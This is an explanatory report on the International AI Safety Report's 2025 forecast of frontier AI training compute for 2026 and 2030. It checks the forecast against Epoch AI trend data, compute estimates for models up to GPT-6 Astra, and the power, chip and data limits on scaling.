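# The International AI Safety Report's 2025 projection of AI training compute for 2026 and 2030

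## What the report projected and the trend behind it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support such a report in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. They reviewed research from before 5 December 2024 and recommended no policies.

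The 2025 International AI Safety Report deals mostly with capabilities, risks and safeguards, but it also forecasts the amount of computation used to train the largest AI models. It projected that, if recent trends continued, this amount would reach roughly 100 times its 2023 level by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030.

### Training compute and its units

The models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The unit for counting this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. In the shorthand for large counts, 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros.

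Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the number of FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, and the whole projection is based on its data. The definition excludes abandoned runs, small experiments and any later use of the model. This leaves out a lot of compute, since research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending, according to the second edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

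In pre-training, traditionally the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training then adapts it for reasoning and particular tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference compute is separate from training compute and covers the operations used to run the finished model, including letting it reason at length before it answers.

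In 2024, pre-training accounted for most training compute. Bengio cites a review of 16 techniques for improving a model after pre-training, most of which needed less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. The growth rate in the list of key findings is for "compute for pre-training", while the projection a few lines later is for "training compute". The text probably uses the terms loosely because post-training needed so little compute that the two amounts were nearly the same.

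### What the forecast says

The International AI Safety Report gives its projection in the key findings of section 1.3, on capabilities in coming years. It projects that if "recent trends continue", AI developers will train models by the end of 2026 "using roughly 100x more training compute than 2023's most compute-intensive models", with the multiple "growing to 10,000x more training compute by 2030".

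Just before the projection, the International AI Safety Report says it is "likely feasible" for developers to keep increasing training resources exponentially, "but this is not guaranteed". Just after, it cites Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling as a reason to think growth on this scale is feasible, depending on investment and policy decisions. It then says it is more likely that "today's pace of scaling will become infeasible after the ...", because of bottlenecks in data, chip production, capital and local energy supply.

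The passage contains a conditional extrapolation, a judgement about feasibility and a warning about the 2030s, all without probabilities. Anyone who cites Bengio as having predicted 10,000-fold growth by 2030 has dropped the condition. The projection is also easier to meet than it may sound, because the executive summary refers only to "some general-purpose AI models" reaching these levels, so a single training run of the right size would be enough.

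The interim edition of May 2024, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), was more cautious about 2026. It projected that training compute would grow 40- to 100-fold by the end of that year, also on the condition that recent trends continued. Over the three years from the end of 2023, a 40-fold rise means growth of 3.4 times a year, and a 100-fold rise means 4.6 times. The final report, eight months later, kept only the top of that range and added the figure for 2030.

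### The trend behind the numbers

Both editions use the same growth rate. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold each year since 2010, or doubled about every six months.

The rate comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models. An older analysis from OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of nearly 12 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* covered about ten times more data and found a doubling time closer to six months. The difference matters for extrapolation, because at OpenAI's rate a 100-fold increase would take less than two years.

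Epoch AI then checked whether the slower trend had held. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has more than 1,000 citations or it set a record on a well-known test.

The forecast concerns the largest models, though, which Epoch AI tracks separately. It defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Frontier compute grew 5.3 times a year over the whole period, but growth slowed around 2018, and the best fit since then is 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9). That estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the recent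 rate to 3.3. For the largest language models alone, compute has grown about 5 times a year since mid-2020 (3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI recommended summarising these rates as 4 to 5 times a year, and the International AI Safety Report used the low end of that range.

Epoch AI also tested how well the trend would have predicted the models of 2023. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained with 3e23 FLOP. Growth of 4 times a year from there gives 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4e25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5 times a year gives 3e25 and 8e25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2e25 and 5e25, each between the two projections. This is decent evidence that the rate describes the early 2020s. It is weaker as a test of forecasting, because the rate came from data that included those models. Using only data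 from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3 and 7 times a year.

Bengio's interim report says there was too little data to tell whether the trend had been changing over a period as short as the 2020s.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. According to Bengio, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year, while the compute used in training runs has grown by a factor of 4, so spending has to roughly triple every year. At these rates, a training run with 100 times the compute would cost about 37 times as much. The trend can last only as long as companies are willing and able to pay for it, which is why the condition at the start of the forecast matters.

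Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, both of Epoch AI, were in the writing group of the report's January 2025 edition. They had also helped build the evidence behind its projection, and co-authored the method for estimating training compute with Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. The database is public, so anyone can recheck it. But the projection extends Epoch AI's trend and therefore adds no independent support for it.

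### Estimating the compute of a model nobody describes

Few developers publish their training compute, so most of the numbers are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, describes two main methods.

One works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported that training took about 2,500 days on a V100 chip, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming 30% utilisation, the total is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion operations per second × 0.3, or about 8.1e21 FLOP.

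The other method works from the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples

If the model sees the same data more than once, each pass counts. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per connection for each example. Running the example forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how to adjust each connection takes about four more. For language models, the examples are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. This method gives an estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. That implies a training set of about 16 trillion tokens.

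Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it can, since the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. When a company discloses neither its hardware nor its data, a model's compute can be estimated from how much compute other models needed to get similar scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

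The International AI Safety Report puts the likely error in the training compute estimates behind its projection at up to a factor of two for most models, and a factor of five for recent models whose developers disclose little, such as GPT-4. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, because the figure depends on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the training run. It gives a wider 90% range for that category, a factor of 31 in either direction.

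Over 14 years of data, such errors hardly affect the slope, provided they aren't all in the same direction. They matter much more for the starting point of a forecast. With growth of 4 times a year, an error of a factor of five equals about 14 months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals about two and a half years.

### The arithmetic

If compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, it grows by a factor of 4^t in t years. A 100-fold increase therefore takes ln 100 / ln 4, or about 3.3 years. A 10,000-fold increase takes twice as long, about 6.6 years, because 10,000 is 100 squared.

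The forecast's "roughly 100x" is a fair summary of the trend of fourfold growth per year, though the exact multiple depends on the starting date. At that rate, compute would grow about 180-fold from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2026, or 64-fold if counted from the end of 2023.

"By 2030" is even vaguer, since it could mean the start or the end of that year. The table shows the result for each reading if training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, and if it grows by a factor of 5, which Epoch AI also considered consistent with its data.

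| Growth rate and starting point | End of 2026 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year, from March 2023 | 180 | 11,600 | 46,000 |
| 4 times a year, from the end of 2023 | 64 | 4,100 | 16,400 |
| 5 times a year, from March 2023 | 420 | 52,000 | 261,000 |
| 5 times a year, from the end of 2023 | 125 | 15,600 | 78,000 |

If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, it passes 100 times that level in the middle of 2026 and 10,000 times in late 2029. This reading fits both published figures best. Fivefold annual growth would make the 2030 estimate about four to six times larger.

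### One hundred times what?

The International AI Safety Report is inconsistent about the starting point of its projection. In the key findings of section 1.3, it measures the increase from "2023's most compute-intensive models", but in the body of that section it measures the same 100-fold and 10,000-fold increases from GPT-4. These starting points differ because, by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 was not the most compute-intensive model of 2023.

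Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, at 5.0e25. With GPT-4 as the baseline, the projection is about 2e27 FLOP for the end of 2026 and about 2e29 for 2030. A literal reading of the key findings uses Gemini as the baseline instead, which raises the projections to 5e27 and 5e29.

Epoch AI's list labels both estimates "low-precision", and they differ by a factor of 2.4, which is less than the factor of five that Bengio allows for a single undisclosed model. With that margin around GPT-4's estimate, the projected level for 2026 could be anywhere from 4e26 to 1e28 FLOP. The start-up Inflection AI was the only developer of one of 2023's largest models to publish a figure, 1e25 FLOP for Inflection-2. Bengio's interim report used that model to illustrate the growth in compute since 2010. Nobody proposed it as the baseline, but its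 figure is the only firm one available, and it would put the projected levels at 1e27 FLOP for 2026 and 1e29 FLOP for 2030.

The difference in training compute between GPT-4 and Gemini equals seven or eight months of growth at 4 times a year. That is minor for a forecast about 2030, but for one due at the end of 2026 it could decide whether a particular training run meets the projection or falls just short. GPT-4 is the more natural baseline, since the report's feasibility figures also use it, but the key findings are what most people read.

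### The forecast a year later

The February 2026 edition doesn't directly update the 100-fold figure, and its numbers for 2030 are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues raise the growth rate for the most compute-intensive models to about 5 times a year. This matches Epoch AI's more recent estimate for frontier language models since 2020, which has an interval of 4 to 6. If that growth continued until 2030, the report says, the largest models could be trained with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. That figure corresponds to five years of growth at this rate (5^5 = 3,125).

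The key findings at the start of the same section give a much smaller figure, with training compute that "could grow 125-fold by 2030" without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data. That equals three years of growth at the same fivefold annual rate, but the text doesn't explain why the figures differ. A technical supplement at the end of the section repeats the old figure of 10,000 times GPT-4.

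According to the 2026 edition, the largest training runs to date likely used more than 1e26 FLOP. A 3,000-fold increase from 1e26 would reach 3e29 FLOP, close to the original projection for 2030. A 125-fold increase would reach only 1.25e28 FLOP, about 17 times less than the GPT-4 version of that projection. The 125-fold figure would match only if the largest run at the time of writing had already used about 1.7e27 FLOP.

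## What had been trained by late 2026

With GPT-4 as the baseline, the 100-fold projection requires a model trained with about 2.1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest training run with a public estimate was for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It used an estimated total of nearly 1e27 FLOP, about 45 times as much as GPT-4. As of early December, the projection looks about twice as high as it should be, though the estimates are rough enough that this could be wrong.

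### The largest runs since GPT-4

For nearly two years after GPT-4, the record for training compute hardly rose. No model from 2024 with a figure on Epoch AI's list exceeds the 5e25 FLOP of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3, the first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6e26 FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4. That works out to growth of about 5 times a year since GPT-4's release, and at that point the projection looked likely to hold.

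| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 (probably too low) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 (speculative) | 7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5e25 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 1e27 | about 45 |

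The figure for GPT-4.5 is the least trustworthy in the table. Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, and that method goes wrong when a model performs badly for its size. GPT-4.5 seems to have done just that. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI news site Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. The interview appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

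An estimate based on training costs is much higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. It also uses $200 million as an illustrative figure for the cost of GPT-4.5's pre-training. If compute is proportional to cost, GPT-4.5 used between 2e26 and 5e26 FLOP, or 10 to 24 times as much as GPT-4.

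Grok 4 was the largest known training run of 2025, but it used only slightly more compute than Grok 3. Some people have suggested that the run reached 1e27 FLOP. Transformer calls that claim dubious and mentions other estimates closer to 1e26. Even 1e27 FLOP would be less than half the projected amount.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had multiplied training compute by roughly 100 with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Another step of that size would have put GPT-5 at the projected level for 2026 more than a year early. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The rough figure of 5e25 FLOP for GPT-5 fits Epoch AI's observation that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

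Epoch AI explains that, until recently, most language models got about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and these made it worthwhile to use far more compute in post-training. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost much less because the starting amount was small.

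For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling the pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling the post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match the original model's performance. This tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. But even a much smaller saving would have made another giant pre-training run look like poor value in early 2025.

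These techniques let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, and applying them to GPT-4.5 itself would have produced a better model still. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's decision not to do so to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. It also takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality training material. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

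OpenAI was also short of chips. The company had around 500,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI training, at the start of 2025, according to You's estimate for Transformer. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. He said that using that many for one run "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. He estimated that a full 100-fold increase over GPT-4's training compute would require 800,000 H100 chips running for months, more than OpenAI owned.

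These explanations are educated guesses from outside the company, but they are consistent with each other, and Epoch AI based a forecast on them in September 2025. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up within eight months, and tripling it then adds substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected the shift to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that shortages of good pre-training data or of practice tasks for reinforcement learning could prevent this.

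The first Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, a short supplement from October 2025, described the same shift. It attributed recent capability gains mainly to new post-training techniques and extra computation at inference, rather than to larger models. For about a year, much of developers' progress came from inference compute, which the projection doesn't count.

### Checking the figure for GPT-6 Astra

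Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 held up. Astra is OpenAI's largest training project so far, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In October 2026, Aatish Bhatia of The New York Times compared the number of calculations behind each generation of GPT. The Italian edition, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), estimates Astra's total at nearly 1e27 operations, more than 50 million times GPT-1's. GPT-1 took 1.8e19, so Astra took at least 9e26, or 43 times as many as GPT-4. A full 1e27 would be 48 times as many.

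Bhatia calls the figures estimates. The GPT-4 figure is the same as Epoch AI's, and the article also uses Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, so the whole series may well come from Epoch AI. If so, the newspaper's figure is not an independent check on the projection's main data source.

However, OpenAI and Nvidia have disclosed enough about the hardware for a rough calculation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) cites a post in which Nvidia's chief executive gave the number as "~100K+" Grace Blackwell units. The article calls these units server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold more than seven million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. According to 吕, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company used more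 than 100,000 GPUs for pre-training at its Stargate data centre in Texas.

Nvidia rates a Grace Blackwell GPU at about 2.5e15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. OpenAI hasn't said which it used, how long the run took or how busy it kept the chips. At 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, 100,000 GPUs give the following multiples of GPT-4:

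| Length of run | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 37 | 74 |
| 120 days | 49 | 99 |
| 240 days | 99 | 197 |

The first entry, for example, is 100,000 GPUs × 2.5e15 operations per second × 0.4 utilisation × 7.8 million seconds, or 7.8e26 FLOP. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, every entry would be a quarter lower.

Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a similar estimate. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Astra had at least four times as many chips, each about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of the same length and utilisation would therefore use about 32 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

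The newspaper's figure is plausible, since it corresponds to about 110 days of training in 16-bit arithmetic or 55 days in 8-bit. A figure of 100 times GPT-4's training compute isn't absurd either, since four months of 8-bit training would be enough to reach it.

Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Even the longest run in the table would fit within that limit. Astra seems to have had less time. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists its knowledge cutoff as April 2026, meaning that the training data go up to that month, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. If most of the pre-training came after the cutoff, it had to fit into four months along with post-training and safety testing. But developers can add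 recent data near the end of a long run, so the cutoff is only weak evidence for a short one.

The table also leaves out any amount above the 100,000 minimum and all post-training compute, both of which would raise the total. Post-training compute was negligible for GPT-4, but after two years of rapid growth it may no longer be.

### Has anyone reached 100 times GPT-4?

The projection for 2026 had probably not been met by late 2026, at least by a publicly known model. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 3.9 times a year, almost exactly the rate behind the projection. From GPT-4 to Astra, it grew only about 3 times a year. All of the slowdown came in the 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra, when the record only doubled. If it had kept growing fourfold each year, the largest model would have used about 124 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the time Astra came out.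 Astra is roughly nine months behind that schedule.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, still shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5 times a year since 2020. This is consistent with the slowdown, because Epoch AI fits its trend to many models over several years, and one slow year at the end changes it little. The record for training compute grew about 3.6 times a year from GPT-3 to Astra.

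The interim report of May 2024 was more accurate than the final one. It projected a 40- to 100-fold increase in training compute by the end of 2026, and Astra falls just inside that range if GPT-4 is the baseline. If the baseline is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the increase is only about 20-fold, which matches neither report's projection.

The simplest way this verdict could be wrong is through an error in the estimates. It would be wrong if Astra's true compute were a little more than twice the newspaper's figure. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch AI considers even its "confident" records accurate only to within a factor of 3. The developers of Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 have not published their training compute either, and any of these models could be larger than Astra.

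The forecast is that developers will train such models, so a model that stays inside a company would count. Epoch AI includes only publicly known models in its data, and often learns of them some time after training. It thinks that the largest models of any given time usually do become public, but that judgement dates from May 2025, and a reporting delay would be especially likely to hide a run from the final weeks of 2026.

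The hardware for a large enough run existed or was close. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, published in December 2025, that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do around 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. xAI's Colossus 2 would probably more than double that by the end of 2026. A whole site would therefore be enough for one such run, if its owner were willing to give up all other uses of the chips. PC Gamer notes that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for its next step. If all of them went into one run like Astra's, it would use about 180 times GPT-4's training compute.

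There is a rumour of such a run. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, repeats a leaker's claim that OpenAI was preparing its largest pre-training run yet, code-named Doug, for late 2026. The article gives no compute figure for Doug, and the same leaker's prediction that Astra would come out in August was slightly wrong. The rumour is only a reason to keep the question open until the end of the year.

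A broader definition of training compute would also raise the totals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. By that measure, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final run was smaller. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Neither addition would show that the projection was right, because GPT-4's figure leaves out experiments too. A fair comparison would include experiments for both GPT-4 and the newer models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4's experiments took.

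### The growth still needed for 2030

Ten thousand times GPT-4's training compute is about 2e29 FLOP, more than 200 times Astra's. If "by 2030" means the end of that year, a little over four years after Astra's release, record training compute has to grow about 3.5-fold a year. If it means the start of 2030, 40 months after the release, compute has to grow about fivefold a year.

If training compute kept growing at its average rate since GPT-4, about 3 times a year, it would fall short of the projection whether that refers to the start or the end of 2030. The largest training run would be less than a fifth of the projected level at the start of the year and roughly half of it, about 1.1e29 FLOP, at the end. If compute grew only as fast as it did between Grok 4 and Astra, about 1.8 times a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be around 1.2e28 FLOP, about one-seventeenth of the projected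 level.

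## Whether 10,000 times is feasible by 2030

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would take far more power, chips and data than any developer has yet put into one model. The January 2025 report's evidence that such a run is feasible comes from Epoch AI's August 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can get 10 to 40% of the available power or chips.

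| Limit | Median (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Median as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e29 | 2e28 to 2e30 | 10,000 |
| Chip production | 9e29 | 1e29 to 5e30 | 40,000 |
| Data | 2e30 | 6e28 to 2e32 | 100,000 |
| Latency | 3e31 | 3e30 to 1e32 | 1.4 million |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. But its median estimate of the largest run that the power supply would allow is also 2e29 FLOP, so at face value the model implies only about even odds of enough power. "Likely" makes sense only because Epoch AI chose cautious inputs, such as assuming that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

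The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls growth at current rates technically feasible until around 2030. It adds that experts disagree about whether energy constraints and a shortage of good data will force developers to change their methods.

### Power

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power needed for a 2e29 FLOP run on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip accounts for up to 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, so the run needed about 27 megawatts.

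A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute:

- Chips do about 1.28 times more operations per watt each year, or 4 times more by 2030.
- Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the number of operations per watt.
- Training runs get 20% longer each year, so by 2030 developers can spread the work over 3 times as many days.

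Together these give a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 megawatts is roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024.

The January 2025 report says that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 1 to 5 GW. Epoch AI gives the same range, but for the power a single campus could supply, not the power a run would need. By Epoch AI's calculation, a run using 5 GW would have to last more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP.

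In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. This newer estimate is higher mainly because it assumes that runs will get only 10 to 20% longer each year. Many already take more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer while better methods keep appearing. If runs didn't get longer at all, the 6 GW in the earlier calculation would become 17 GW.

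No planned site comes close to these figures. The largest on Epoch AI's list in November 2026 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should have about 2.3 GW for computing hardware in 2028. OpenAI shares that campus with Microsoft and plans another 1.75 GW in New Mexico. Even if OpenAI could use the full capacity of both sites for one training run, it would have only about 4 GW, not counting power for cooling.

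A 2e29 FLOP run would probably have to use several sites. Each site would process part of each batch of training examples, and the sites would exchange their updates to the model. Epoch AI calculated that with one current network switch per site, each exchange would take about five seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would cap the run at 3e28 FLOP. With many better switches working in parallel, it estimated a cap of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP by 2030. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it is unclear how far apart they were.

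Spreading the run out doesn't help unless one company controls enough power overall. Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have 90 GW of capacity by 2030, about 30 GW of it for AI. It guessed that the leading company would hold a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of that, or 8 GW, to one run. The 80% now looks too high, since Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that training, experiments and inference each take about a third of AI power. With a third, the run would get only 3.3 GW. But Epoch AI and EPRI also consider more than 50 GW of US AI capacity plausible by 2030, which would raise the figure to about 5.5 GW. That is roughly what the original calculation requires, with no margin if runs stay short.

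Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to building power plants, because Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. The grid is harder to expand quickly. In 2024, new US power plants waited about five years on average for a grid connection, and new transmission lines took about ten years. Politics can also delay plants and pipelines. Two utilities challenged Amazon's attempt to buy 960 megawatts directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant because they thought Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

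Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating their own power from gas or solar. Epoch AI (2025) also found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. A company could therefore wait until 2028 to start on a site for 2030 if it had already arranged the power.

### Chips and data centres

A 2e29 FLOP run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply has to reach about 100 million. Epoch AI's median projection was much higher, with 100 million available for a single run alone and a range of 20 to 400 million.

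AI chip production is limited mostly by its later stages, when the processor is joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. Both the memory and the packaging were in short supply in 2024. There was no shortage of processor wafers, since Nvidia's projected 2 million H100s for that year needed only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory were still the bottlenecks in 2025.

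The supply of computing capacity has grown quickly anyway. Epoch AI had expected chip production to rise by 30 to 100% a year and each chip to get about 44% faster, so new capacity would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. It estimates that the actual rate has been about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

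By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, and one 2e29 FLOP run would have needed all of them. The total had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million were sold that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027, and even with 1.5-fold growth it will do so in 2028. Chip production therefore looks like less of a problem than it did in 2024.

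The more doubtful assumption is that one training run could get such a large share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that the largest runs use only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. At a share of 2.5%, a 2e29 FLOP run would not be possible until the world had 800 million H100-equivalents, which would happen around the end of 2029 with 2.5-fold growth in yearly additions.

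The largest data centre's capacity has grown even faster than total capacity. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. The estimate rests on only ten data centres that have held the record, and varying the data within their likely errors gives factors from 2.3 to 5.1 a year.

The record will probably not rise for a while. Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, a site that size could do about 7.6e27 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 360 times GPT-4's training compute, but less than 4% of the level projected for 2030.

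Growth should then return to its trend. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, enough for about 1,200 times GPT-4's compute in 100 days or 3,300 times in nine months. If the capacity of the largest site then kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 20 million H100-equivalents by mid-2029. However, Epoch AI doesn't think its data reliably cover the largest sites after 2028, and it considers delays more likely than early completions.

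### Data

Developers want to train larger models on more data, because adding parameters alone gives poor value. Under the widely used Chinchilla rule, training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, this gives:

training compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. By the formula, that is enough for a 7.5e28 FLOP training run. A 2e29 FLOP run would need about 820 trillion tokens.

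Pictures and video could fill the gap. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. That conversion rate is little more than a guess, with plausible values from 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much training on video improves a model's reasoning. After filtering for quality and allowing for repeated use, the total could be from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, so data has the widest range of the four limits.

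Epoch AI left synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models, out of these estimates. Synthetic data is most useful where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In programming, for instance, a model can write many solutions and the developer can keep those that pass automatic tests. Epoch AI estimated that making enough good data this way would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. It also warned that models trained on too much of their own output might stop improving or get worse, and that imperfect checking limits the quality of the data.

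Synthetic data looks more promising now than in 2024, because reasoning training depends on it. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens from them. *AI in 2030* concludes that human-written text may run out before 2030 but that data in general won't.

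Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic about text. Many recent models are "mixture of experts" designs, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. They need less compute for the same performance, but more data. Nesov estimates that if a model uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token, the best ratio could be 240 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. A 2e29 FLOP run would then need about 2,800 trillion tokens.

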